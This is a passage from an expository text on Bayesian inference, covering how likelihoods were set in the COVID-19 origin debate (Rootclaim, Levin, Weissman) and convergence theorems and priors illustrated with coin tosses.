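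## The origin of COVID-19: likelihoods set by judgement

People who disagree about the origin of COVID-19 have much less data for setting likelihoods than the aircraft search teams, who could measure how well their sonar worked and study earlier crashes. One hypothesis is that the virus passed to people from an infected animal, perhaps at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, China, where many of the first known patients worked or shopped. Another is that it escaped from a laboratory in the same city, where scientists were studying related bat viruses. New pandemics are too rare for anyone to count how often each kind of origin produces evidence like this, so people have to set most of the likelihoods by judgement. Some people using Bayes' theorem have become nearly certain of a natural origin, and others nearly certain of a leak.

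### The Rootclaim debate

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf runs Rootclaim, a project that applies explicit Bayesian calculations to disputed questions. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, took the bet and argued for a natural origin. The two sides agreed on Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who has worked on viruses, as judges. After about 15 hours of argument, each judge separately decided in Miller's favor.

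The blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes, describes the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* and compares six Bayesian estimates of the odds. They came from Miller, Wilf, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 10^23. Much of that gap came from Miller's extreme figures, which Alexander later explained were "100% trolling" in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. Without those figures, the estimates differed by a factor of about ten million. Those of the four people who were not debaters differed by a factor of 50.

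Those four all leaned heavily towards a natural origin, so a factor of 50 did not change which side they favoured. It would in a closer case, because changing the odds by a factor of 16 is enough to turn an 80% probability of a leak into an 80% probability of a natural origin.

### Odds of 14,900 to 1 for a leak

The economist Andrew Levin reached a very different answer from the judges. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2025), he multiplied four likelihood ratios, all favouring a leak.

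| Evidence | Ratio for a leak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The outbreak began in China | 2.3 | China has 43.6% of the estimated world risk of a leak, but 19.4% of the people living in range of bats with related viruses |
| It began in Wuhan, given that it began in China | 20 | Wuhan produces about 20% of China's research on bat coronaviruses, but has about 1% of its people |
| Where and when patients with no known link to the market fell ill | 27 | A statistical model of cases across the city |
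| Where and when market vendors fell ill | 12 | A comparison of the pattern among the stalls |

The product is about 14,900. Levin starts with equal priors, so the posterior odds are also 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against a leak would finish with 149 to 1 in favour.

The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues had used much of the same case data in 2022 to argue that the pandemic began at the market. According to Weissman's *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (2026), Worobey told journalists that two papers he had worked on made a natural origin "THE ONLY plausible scenario". That statement contains no number, but Levin gives rough odds for a similar one. In 2021 a World Health Organization panel called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", which Levin takes to mean odds of at least 100 to 1 in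 favour of a natural origin.

Levin's first two ratios depend on what one decides to count. To estimate the risk of a leak in each country, Levin divided its number of research papers on bat coronaviruses by its income per person, assuming that poorer countries have less safe laboratories. Together, the two ratios imply that 8.7% of leaks would happen in Wuhan, compared with 0.19% of natural outbreaks. Miller looked only at regions where people eat wild animals that may have caught viruses from bats, and estimated that about 1.5% of natural outbreaks would start in Wuhan, or 5% to 10% if its role as a trading centre matters. With Levin's figure for leaks and Miller's 1.5%, the combined ratio falls from about 45 to about 6. With Miller's 10%, it falls to slightly below 1, so the location no longer favours a leak.

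### How much the market cluster is worth

According to Miller, the first five officially confirmed patients were vendors at the market, and about half of the first 40 had some connection to it. Wilf disputed whether these were the earliest cases, but both sides accepted that there was an early cluster at the market. They disagreed about how much more probable that cluster was under one hypothesis than under the other.

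Miller thought a natural pandemic would obviously tend to start where people sold wild animals, whereas a virus leaked from a laboratory could surface anywhere in the city. About 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so he put the chance of a leaked virus surfacing there at 1 in 10,000. He also weighted places by how busy they were. The market ranked about 1,600th in Wuhan for check-ins on the social network Weibo, which suggested a chance of less than 1 in 1,600.

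Wilf objected that 1 in 10,000 is only half of a likelihood ratio. Like the 1 in 73 million in the Clark trial, it means little without the probability of the same evidence under the rival hypothesis. He put that probability at under 3%, because few people had named markets as the most likely place for a new virus to reach humans, and in the SARS outbreak of 2002 the virus had mostly reached them through restaurants and food handlers. He also thought a leaked virus had at least a 1% chance of causing an early cluster at this market, because it was crowded, the same vendors returned every day, and later outbreaks in Beijing, Singapore and Thailand had centred on markets.

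Miller replied that the Beijing outbreak had started with contaminated frozen fish, so it showed only that markets start outbreaks when infected goods arrive. Cases at the Wuhan market had doubled about every 3.5 days, the same rate as elsewhere, so he saw no sign that the market was an unusually good place for the virus to spread.

Alexander first used Miller's ratio of 10,000, then divided it by four after Wilf persuaded him that a natural outbreak in Wuhan could also have started outside the market. He divided the result by five because Wilf was so sure that the ratio was wrong.

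| | Cluster if the origin was natural | Cluster if there was a leak | Ratio for a natural origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | close to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Alexander | about 25% | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500, reduced to 500 |
| Wilf | under 3% | at least 1% | under 3 |

Wilf thought that the lack of direct evidence of infected animals at the market removed even the small advantage in the last row.

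Levin's calculation uses the pattern of cases around the city and among the stalls, but leaves out the fact that there was a large early cluster at the market. Michael Weissman, a physicist who thinks a laboratory origin much more probable, points out this omission and accepts that including the cluster would help the market hypothesis, though not by a huge factor. If the cluster favoured the market by as much as Miller claimed, and one could simply multiply that factor in, Levin's 14,900 to 1 would shrink to about 1.5 to 1.

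### How the cases came to light

Worobey and colleagues emphasised that patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it, on average, than patients with a link. The team took this as a sign that the virus had spread from the market into the neighbourhood.

Weissman thinks the pattern may come from how investigators looked for patients. Chinese investigators searched for people who had been to the market, and they also searched hospitals and streets near it. An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the pattern. Suppose there are 500 patients with a link to the market and 500 without, and that 20% of each group live nearby. Investigators find half of the linked patients wherever they live, half of the unlinked patients who live nearby, and 5% of the unlinked patients who live further away. They would find 250 linked patients, of whom 20% live nearby, and 70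 unlinked patients, of whom 71% live nearby. The unlinked patients would seem to cluster around the market, even though the same share of each group lives nearby.

If the search worked like this, the pattern would be likely wherever the virus came from, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. As with the clinic that reported only its positive tests, the likelihood has to account for how people collected the evidence as well as what they found.

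Astral Codex Ten replies to this kind of criticism that Worobey's team counted only patients who fell ill in December 2019, and that a link to the market became part of the official diagnosis only on 3 January. In one group of hospitals, 10 of the 19 earliest patients had a link, and doctors had seen them before anyone suspected the market. Worobey also found that the patients diagnosed before 3 January were at least as concentrated around the market as the rest. Weissman counters with an entry in the World Health Organization's report, which says that a search using exposure to the market as a criterion began on 30 December, and a search of nearby hospitals and streets a day later.

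Worobey and a colleague, Florence Débarre, also answered Weissman with a simulation. A few infected people pass the virus to many others while most pass it to nobody. In the simulation, such uneven spread meant that the unlinked patients could easily have lived closer to the market than the linked ones by chance. Weissman replied that they had tested only whether the unlinked patients would live closer at all, whereas those patients actually lived at about 70% of the linked patients' distance. When Weissman ran the simulation with that figure, the result was improbable unless the virus moved in very short steps among people near the market. Débarre and Worobey had suggested how it might do so, but a virus that spread so locally could have produced the same cluster however it first reached the neighbourhood. Weissman concludes that the home addresses are not much evidence for or against a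 market origin.

### Hypotheses that are too vague

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, briefly assessed Levin's paper in the blog post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*. Gelman had not checked the biology and did not say whether the conclusion was right. He thought the main difficulty was the likelihoods more than the priors, partly because "lab leak" and "natural origin" are *composite hypotheses*, meaning each covers many different stories.

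As with the catch-all hypothesis, the likelihood is a weighted average over those stories:

P(E | H) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁ | H) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂ | H) + …

Suppose that an early cluster at the market has a probability of 80% if the virus came from an animal there, and 1 in 1,000 if it came from an animal somewhere else. Someone who thinks that 90% of natural outbreaks would start at this market gets a likelihood of 72% for "natural origin". Someone who thinks that 3% would start there gets 2.5%. Two people who agree on the first two probabilities can therefore differ by a factor of almost 30 in this likelihood, because they mean different things by "natural origin". Miller and Wilf differed by roughly this factor on the natural side of their ratio.

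The same problem affects Levin's third factor. To get 27, Levin divided the centre of Wuhan into squares of about one kilometre and compared two formulas for where new patients without a link to the market would appear. In the formula for a natural origin, new cases were more likely in squares that were densely populated or close to earlier market cases. The formula for a leak added a term for the side of the Yangtze River where the Wuhan Institute of Virology and several other laboratories stand. Removing population density from the natural formula raises the ratio in favour of a leak from 27 to 560 million. Few people who believe in a market origin would leave out population density, but the hypothesis of a natural origin doesn't specify whether to include it. Weissman, who sympathizes with Levin's conclusion, also calls the details of such models somewhat arbitrary and advises against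 taking any exact factor too seriously.

Levin uses the last two factors to compare a leak only with an outbreak that began at the market. A natural outbreak that began elsewhere in Wuhan might predict the later cases as well as a leak does. In that case, only the first two factors would count against it, and the ratio would be 46 instead of 14,900. Weissman made a similar point in a comment on Gelman's post. In his own calculation, he divides natural origins into those at the market and all others, and leaks into those of modified and unmodified viruses.

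Splitting a hypothesis also makes it harder to rescue it with an extra assumption without accounting for that assumption's probability. Yuri Deigin, who argued Wilf's side in the session on genetics, suggested that researchers might have wanted to imitate nature, which would explain why parts of the virus look natural. Rootclaim gives this story the same likelihood as a natural origin for each such feature, but multiplies the story's probability by the chance that researchers would have had that aim. If that chance is 5%, the story starts with a twentieth of the probability of a leak.

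This assumes that people can tell what each hypothesis predicts. The essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* recommends imagining a world in which the hypothesis is true, in enough detail to work out what else would follow. This is easy for "the patient is ill", because everyone has met ill people, but much harder for a leak from a laboratory whose records outsiders have only partly seen.

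### Evidence chosen after the fact

Gelman's other concern was how people decide what counts as data. Anyone who looks at enough features of a virus will find something odd. If a virus has 50 independent features, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of looking suspicious, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Reporting only that feature, with a likelihood ratio of 50, would make an ordinary virus look like strong evidence of something unusual.

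The most disputed feature is the furin cleavage site, a short stretch that helps the virus infect cells in human airways. None of the hundreds of other known viruses in its immediate family has one, and some people have treated this as odds of several hundred to one against a natural origin. The essay *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* objects that people are studying this virus because it caused a pandemic, not because it was picked at random from the family. A virus that causes a pandemic is likely to have some rare feature that helps it spread.

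To take an extreme case, suppose that no virus in this family could cause a pandemic without such a site. Every natural pandemic from the family would then involve one, so the probability of finding the site, given a natural origin, would be 1. The site's rarity would lower the prior probability of a natural origin, because it would make natural pandemics of this kind less common. Lowering the likelihood for the same reason would count the rarity twice.

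Alexander does not think the site was simply picked out in hindsight, because people were already discussing a leak before anyone noticed it. He is less sure about the city. Nobody wrote down beforehand which coincidences would count, although an outbreak in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory looks like one that anyone would have named.

Choosing features after the fact can also lead people to test them on only one side. Early samples of the virus belonged to two lineages that differed by two mutations. In 2022 Jonathan Pekar, Worobey and colleagues calculated that this pattern was about 60 times as probable with two jumps from animals to people as with one. Two jumps would fit a market with several infected animals better than a single accident in a laboratory. The ratio fell to 4.3 after Angus McCowan, a critic of the paper, found three coding errors.

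Weissman (2025), in *Bayesian Re-Analysis of the Phylogenetic Topology of Early SARS-CoV-2 Case Sequences*, argues that a more basic error remained: the team set more conditions for a single jump than for two. For a single jump, a simulated outbreak had to produce two lineages that each branched many times at the start, were similar in size and were two mutations apart. Only 34 of 1,100 simulations (3.1%) did so. For two jumps, the team required only the early branching. Each jump had a 47.5% chance of producing it, so the chance that both would was 22.6%. These figures, together with a further adjustment for which lineage came first, gave the ratio of 4.3.

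Weissman compares this to a burglary in which a witness saw a blue Toyota drive away. It would be unfair to ask how likely one suspect is to drive a blue Toyota and how likely the other is to drive a car. When Weissman applies the missing requirements to two jumps, the lineages have an 18.2% chance of being similar enough in size and, on fairly generous assumptions, a 19.3% chance of being two mutations apart:

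0.226 × 0.182 × 0.193 ≈ 0.8%

The evidence then favours a single jump by 3.9 to 1, although Pekar's team had picked these features because they seemed to suggest two. Weissman does not think this rules out two jumps, and a single jump could still have happened at the market. Alexander, who had not examined the criticisms of the paper in detail, replied that his view did not depend on it, since the virus could have reached people once, at the market, and then mutated there.

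### Multiplying items that are not independent

During the debate Miller showed a slide that multiplied about twenty unlikely steps and got a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ for a leak. Alexander calls the slide "just awful", even if Miller meant it partly as a joke. Two of its steps concerned the furin cleavage site. If there was a 1 in 10 chance that researchers would choose such an unusual design, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add a particular extra piece to it, multiplying gives 1 in 200. But researchers who make one odd choice may be experimenting with odd designs, which would make a second odd choice more likely. As with the two cot deaths, the second probability has to take the first event into account. If half of the researchers who made the first choice would also make the second, the combined probability is 1 in 20.

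Small errors of this kind compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If someone underestimates each of twenty probabilities by a factor of two, the product is too small by a factor of about a million. Two people who disagree only slightly about each probability can therefore disagree enormously about the product.

The essay on coincidences shows that it is just as easy to produce a huge number in favour of a market origin. Suppose Wuhan has 1,000 busy indoor places where an outbreak could have surfaced after a leak. The chance of it surfacing at the market is then 1 in 1,000. Both early lineages seem to have appeared near the market, so squaring this gives 1 in a million. The figure is not meant to be taken seriously. If one lineage was already spreading at the market and the other developed from it, finding the second nearby is hardly a further coincidence, and the figure should stay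 close to 1 in 1,000.

Levin deals with this problem by making each factor conditional on the earlier ones. The second factor, for example, is the probability that the outbreak was in Wuhan, given that it was in China. This makes the multiplication valid, but the conditional probabilities still have to be right. Alexander and Miller used a prior for a pandemic starting in a laboratory, a factor for its location in Wuhan and another for how easily a virus could have escaped from the institute there. They could not agree whether this counted one consideration twice.

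### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

Wilf had a more general objection to Miller's 1 in 10,000, which he illustrated with DNA evidence. A prosecutor says that only one person in a billion has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, and that the defendant has it. The likelihood ratio in favour of guilt is lower than the billion this suggests, because a laboratory can mix up samples, someone can plant evidence, and an innocent person's belongings can end up at the scene.

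Take laboratory error alone. Let r be the probability that an innocent person shares the profile by coincidence, and e the probability that an error produces a false match. An innocent defendant will match if there is an error, or if there is no error but there is a coincidence:

P(match | innocent) = e + (1 − e) × r

This is never smaller than e, and the probability of a match if the defendant is guilty is never greater than 1. Therefore

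likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (e + (1 − e) × r) ≤ 1/e

If e is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is at most about 500 for a profile that 1 person in 1,000 shares, 999 for 1 in a million, and just under 1,000 for 1 in a billion. Beyond a certain point, a rarer profile barely raises the ratio. The only way to raise the limit is to make errors less likely, for instance by having a second laboratory test a fresh sample.

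The difference can decide a case. Suppose the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 10,000 that the defendant is guilty. A ratio of a billion would raise those odds to 100,000 to 1, while a ratio of 1,000 would raise them only to 1 to 10, a 9% probability of guilt.

The same reasoning applies to an argument that might be mistaken. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Miller was wrong to treat the market as a random place for a leaked virus to surface, and that in this case the chance of a cluster there was 10%. The probability of the cluster after a leak is then

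0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

or about 1 in 196. The likelihood ratio can be no more than 196, although Miller's argument still has a 95% chance of being right.

Wilf added that very large ratios on both sides of a dispute should make people suspicious. If the market cluster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing after a leak, and the furin cleavage site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of evolving naturally, then a 1 in 10,000 coincidence happened whichever hypothesis is true. More likely, someone has made a mistake. Alexander found this persuasive enough to reduce some of his own figures.

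Allowing for error in this way is fair only if both sides do it. Wilf said he could have claimed odds of a million to one against the furin cleavage site evolving naturally, but used a factor of only 20 or 30 to allow for error. Miller himself gave the site a factor of 50. Wilf complained that the judges had compared his cautious figure with Miller's uncorrected 10,000 for the market. The judges denied that their verdicts rested on these calculations.

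Alexander accepts the principle but warns against taking it too far. One could list a hundred extremely unlikely events that would stop the sun from rising tomorrow, such as an asteroid strike, the sun exploding or aliens deciding to destroy it. Someone too humble to be more than 99% sure that any one of them won't happen would calculate the chance of a sunrise as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Part of the mistake here is counting one doubt a hundred times. The possibility that one has misunderstood astronomy altogether is a single possible error that affects every item on the list. Allowing a 1% chance of that error would reduce the probability of a sunrise to no less than about 99%, and even that is far too cautious after so many sunrises. Alexander also points out that very strong evidence is common. The odds against winning a lottery may be 100 million to 1, but a winner who has cashed the cheque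 has good reason to believe they won.

It is hard to know how large this allowance should be. A DNA laboratory can estimate its error rate by testing samples whose source it knows, but nobody has a comparable record for arguments about where pandemics begin. Alexander could not say whether 1 in 10,000 should become 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. Even a rough allowance greatly changes a figure like Levin's. Odds of 14,900 to 1 are a probability of 99.993%. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is worthless and the probability should stay at 50%, the overall probability of a leak falls to about 95%.

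### Whether the numbers were worth having

Losing the debate did not change Wilf's mind. By the time it ended, Rootclaim had published a revised analysis that gave a leak an even higher probability. Wilf thought that Miller had won most of the arguments about individual facts by knowing more of them, but that the judges had combined the evidence incorrectly. He also thought he should have explained the method better. He offered to debate again, preferably in writing and with more feedback from the judges during the debate.

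The judges had less faith in the method. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before attempting a calculation, and was "not convinced" that calculation was an appropriate way to estimate the odds. He offered his own numbers because he thought it only fair after criticizing Rootclaim's at such length. Van Treuren reached a conclusion by both intuition and calculation, and was relieved when the two agreed. He thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because intuition still shapes the choice of evidence and values, where it is harder to see.

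Alexander's first calculation gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin because it contained errors, but he had planned to ignore the result and go on believing the probability was about 90%. He thinks such cases involve too much evidence that is too hard to turn into numbers. He suggests that if Wilf believes the method works when skilled people use it, Wilf should train five others and see whether they independently reach the same answers.

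Gelman also doubts that Bayesian inference is the right approach to a question like this, but he defended publishing such analyses because specialists can then criticize them. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman see more value in the method. In *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms* (2022), they propose separating beliefs based on earlier epidemics from inferences based on evidence about this virus. Some experts who lean towards a natural origin think the direct evidence for it is weak and rely mainly on the history of other outbreaks. Others think the direct evidence is conclusive. The two groups may state similar conclusions, but a new finding about earlier epidemics should affect the first group much more.

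The Rootclaim debate supports this more modest use of the numbers. Miller and Wilf gave the furin cleavage site similar weights. They disagreed most about the market cluster, which one of them gave almost no weight and the other a factor of 10,000. Writing out the weights reduces the dispute to questions that more research could help answer, such as how often outbreaks surface at markets when the virus came from somewhere else. But after 15 hours of debate and a few emails with Wilf, Alexander still could not tell exactly why Wilf was so sure.

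## A run of coin tosses: what more evidence does and does not guarantee

Two people who disagree about a coin can keep tossing it, whereas Miller and Wilf could not rerun the start of the pandemic. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, enough tosses will bring people with different priors to the same correct answer. Bayesians often cite these results when critics complain that Bayesian conclusions depend too much on a person's prior. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because finding the truth is certain only according to the person's own prior, and because the guarantee no longer holds if the true hypothesis is not among those the person is considering.

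Suppose that Ana and Boris are watching someone toss a coin that may be bent. The coin's *bias* is the probability that it lands heads on any one toss, which could be any number from 0 to 1. Ana thinks every bias is equally likely. Boris thinks the coin is probably close to fair, and puts about 95% of his credence between 0.4 and 0.6. Statisticians would write Ana's prior as Beta(1,1) and Boris's as Beta(50,50). A Beta(a,b) prior gives each bias p a weight proportional to

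p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Ana's exponents are both zero, so every bias has the same weight. Boris's are both 49, so most of the weight is on biases near 0.5.

A run of h heads and t tails has a likelihood of p^h × (1 − p)^t. Multiplying this by the prior just adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t). The average bias under the posterior, which is also the probability of heads on the next toss, is

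(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

A prior of this kind therefore has the same effect as having already seen a + b tosses, a of them heads. Ana's prior is equivalent to two tosses and Boris's to 100.

| Heads | Tosses | Ana's estimate | Boris's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 70 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 700 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 7,000 | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

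After 100 tosses they still disagree. Ana is about 98% sure that the bias is above 0.6, while Boris thinks this is about as likely as not. After 10,000 tosses both are practically certain of it, and statisticians would say their priors have washed out. How long this takes depends on the prior. Someone who started with Beta(5000,5000) would still estimate 0.60 after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, and for a run of any length, some prior is concentrated enough that the run barely changes the estimate.

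### Whether there is a right prior

*Subjective Bayesians* hold that any prior is permissible if it is coherent, meaning at least that it obeys the laws of probability. On this view, neither Ana nor Boris has made a mistake. A common worry is that this permits almost any opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply: people with different backgrounds should not have to agree at once, so long as shared evidence brings their opinions closer together.

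*Objective Bayesians* think that a prior should also be impartial. Many of them appeal to the *principle of indifference*, under which possibilities get equal credence unless there is a reason to favour one. Ana seems to have applied it to the coin's possible biases, but she could have applied it to sequences of tosses instead. Two tosses can come out in four ways, and if each has a probability of 1/4, a head on the first toss leaves the probability of a head on the second at 1/2. The same holds for longer runs, so even after 99 heads in a row, the probability of another head would still be 1/2. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met this problem when he gave equal probability to every complete description of a set of objects. He then changed the starting probabilities so that past cases would count as evidence about new ones (Norton 2011, *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*).

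Even if Ana considers only biases, the result of applying the principle depends on how she describes them. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about p², the chance of two heads in a row. Spreading credence evenly over p gives a 50% chance that the bias is below 0.5, but spreading it evenly over p² gives only a 25% chance, because p² is below 0.25 when the bias is below 0.5.

Norton still accepts the principle of indifference. He thinks we should treat two possibilities alike if we have no reason to distinguish them, and that the fault lies in trying to represent complete ignorance by a probability. A low probability expresses disbelief. Someone who knows nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius cannot express their ignorance with a low credence in life, because that would require a high credence in its absence. Assigning 1/2 to each possibility also fails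 when there are more than two, since three exclusive possibilities cannot all have a probability of 1/2.

Treating ignorance as a spread of small probabilities can produce confidence without evidence. Norton's example is Peter van Inwagen's answer to the question of why anything exists. Van Inwagen argues that nothing can exist in only one way, while something can exist in infinitely many ways, so if all these possibilities are about equally probable, the probability that something exists is 1. Norton proposes representing complete ignorance on a scale with only three values, one each for certain truth, certain falsehood and everything in between.

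Some Bayesians represent ignorance with a set of priors instead of one. Norton objects that this is a complicated imitation of his middle value. Subjective Bayesians can concede that no prior is neutral and that Ana's is one opinion among many. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that a flat prior adds nothing to the data.

### Certainty that the coin is fair

Clara is certain that the coin is fair. She remains certain after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, although a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads would make that run about 10^357 times more probable than a fair coin would. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot uses a person like this to show how a starting point can insulate a belief from all evidence. Clara's belief about the coin will be true only if it was true at the start. She also makes the same forecasts as someone who considers every sequence of tosses equally probable.

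The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that people never give a credence of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. If we gave it 0, even astronauts who returned with samples of the cheese could not change our minds.

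Another argument for the rule does not depend on learning. A contradiction is not true in any possible circumstances, so it seems wrong to give the same credence of 0 to a false claim that could have been true. In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony separately showed that breaking the rule exposes a person to bets that can lose money but cannot make any. Clara, for example, should be willing to pay $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if the coin is fair and nothing if it isn't. Not everyone thinks that accepting such a bet is irrational, since it doesn't guarantee a loss.

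Ana's prior poses a more serious difficulty for the rule. She gives a credence of 2% to a bias between 0.49 and 0.51, 0.2% to a bias between 0.499 and 0.501, and 0 to a bias of exactly 0.5. No number of tosses would raise that last figure, even though her estimate would get ever closer to 0.5 if the coin were fair. To be able to conclude that the coin is exactly fair, she has to start with some credence in that possibility. If she had put half of her credence on exactly 0.5 and spread the rest evenly, 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would make her about 99% sure that the coin was fair.

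But Ana does not seem incoherent. Some defenders of the rule say that her credence in an exactly fair coin should be infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Others drop the numerical requirement and ask only that she consider an exactly fair coin more probable than a contradiction. Conditionalization also breaks the strict rule, since anyone who becomes certain that a toss landed heads must give tails a credence of 0.

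### What the convergence theorems prove

Joseph Doob proved the best-known convergence theorem in 1949. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) describe how it applies to an endless run of tosses in *Deceptive Credences*. As the tosses accumulate, a person's credence in any hypothesis that the complete run would settle will, with probability 1, approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The result requires the person to update by conditionalization and to have a *countably additive* prior, which means that the usual rule for adding the probabilities of exclusive possibilities still holds when there are infinitely many of them.

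The condition about the complete run matters. Ana could never learn from the tosses whether a fair coin is a dime or a quarter, because either would have the same chance of landing heads.

In the theorem, "with probability 1" means with probability 1 under the person's own prior. Clara gives a probability of 1 to the coin being fair, so she also gives a probability of 1 to ending up with the right answer. If the bias is 0.7, she will always be wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because her prior probability that 70% of tosses will land heads in the long run is 0.

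A stronger result holds for coins. In 1963 David Freedman showed that if a process has a finite number of possible outcomes, a prior leads to the truth whenever it gives some credence to every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis, however small. Ana and Boris both meet this condition for every possible bias, so each of them will, with probability 1, converge on the coin's actual bias. That probability is calculated from the actual bias, not from their priors. A fair coin could still land heads only a third of the time for ever and mislead them both, but the probability of that is zero.

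This reassurance does not apply to every statistical problem. If each observation can have infinitely many outcomes, as with a count that has no upper limit, a prior can be spread over all the hypotheses and still converge on a false one. Belot (2013) explains in *Bayesian Orgulity* that in such problems most priors, in one mathematical sense of "most", fail to converge on the truth for most hypotheses. Some priors always succeed, but a person has to choose one of them.

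Another theorem concerns agreement instead of truth. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people's opinions merge if they start with enough in common. Whenever Boris gives something a probability of 0, Ana does too, so she can be certain that their probabilities for everything still to come will get arbitrarily close as they see the same tosses. The condition also holds with their names swapped, so Boris can be certain of this too. The condition fails for Ana and Clara, because Clara is certain that half of the tosses will land heads in the long run, and Ana gives that exact share a probability of 0.

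The theorem therefore supports the subjective Bayesians' reply only for people who already agree about what is impossible. Neither theorem gives the number of tosses needed.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot thinks these theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. He calls the fault "orgulity", an old word for pride, and illustrates it with a guessing game. God shows you an endless sequence of heads and tails, one toss at a time, and after each toss you have to guess whether the share of heads will settle at exactly 50% in the long run. Any finite run of tosses is compatible with either answer.

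Suppose you have 50% credence that a coin is fair and 50% that it lands heads with probability 0.7. When asked whether it is fair, you say yes whenever that seems more probable. Some sequences of tosses would keep you changing your answer forever, by alternating between an even mix of heads and tails, until you say yes, and mostly heads, until you say no. Yet you must give all such sequences together a probability of 0, because under either hypothesis you would settle on the right answer with probability 1.

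Belot proves that sequences like these are "typical" in a sense that doesn't involve probability. The definition uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by any finite run of heads and tails. A property is typical if the second player can make the finished sequence have it, whatever the first player does. The second player can always add a run that makes you say yes, followed by one that makes you say no. The same strategy works against anyone who, after any finite run, could still change their mind given more tosses.

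Belot objects to Bayesians' confidence rather than their failure, since non-Bayesian methods fail at this game too. A sensible person would choose the best available method and admit that it might never find the answer. By the theorem, a Bayesian must give that possibility probability 0, although the same person can admit that tosses will never distinguish a dime from a quarter.

Adam Elga replies in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the charge does not apply to Bayesians who do not require countable additivity. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti had already rejected that requirement because of an imaginary lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, each ticket must have a probability of 0, since the total would exceed 1 if every ticket had the same positive probability. But one ticket is certain to win, so countable additivity would require the zeros to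 add up to 1, which they cannot. Without countable additivity, Doob's theorem no longer applies, so a person may give their own failure a positive probability, even 1.

Gong and colleagues doubt that this counts as modesty. They consider someone whose prior breaks countable additivity in a way Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proposed in 2019. This person starts with a 10% credence that the share of heads will keep swinging forever between nearly 0 and nearly 100%. On every sequence except one, that credence falls to exactly 0 after a finite number of tosses and stays there, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The person admits beforehand to a 10% chance of being misled this way. But once misled, they are as certain of the falsehood as they would be if it were true, and will make the same decisions.

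Ordinary priors can mislead too. Ana and Boris both treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant, so they must be certain that the share of heads will settle at some value. Suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails 9 times, heads 90 times, tails 900 times, and so on. The share of heads will keep swinging between about 9% and 91%, but both will remain certain that it will settle. The difference is that their priors gave such sequences a probability of 0, and so gave no indication that this could happen.

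Other replies question Belot's standard of what is typical. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) point out that this standard also requires extreme opinions. Sequences in which the share of heads keeps swinging widely count as typical, so anyone certain of seeing a typical sequence would have to be certain that the share would never settle. The paper's alternative is to call credences modest if shared evidence can resolve disputes between people who hold them. Simon Huttegger argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry disappears if we ask about a very large but finite number of observations. *Pride and Probability* (2024) finds several classes of question for which Bayesian success is typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class also contains questions for which it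 isn't.

Belot's objection is therefore strongest for questions about the infinite future that no finite run of tosses could answer. It gives Ana little reason to doubt her estimate of the coin's bias, provided the coin has one.

### When the true bias is not on the list

Suppose now that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but that David considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%, and thinks them equally likely. Each head has a probability of 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under the other, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 50% by 0.625. Each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 50% are

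0.625^60 × 2.5^40 ≈ 4,700 to 1

David is now 99.98% sure of a false hypothesis, and more tosses make him more confident in it. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in its favor are about 5 × 10^36 to 1.

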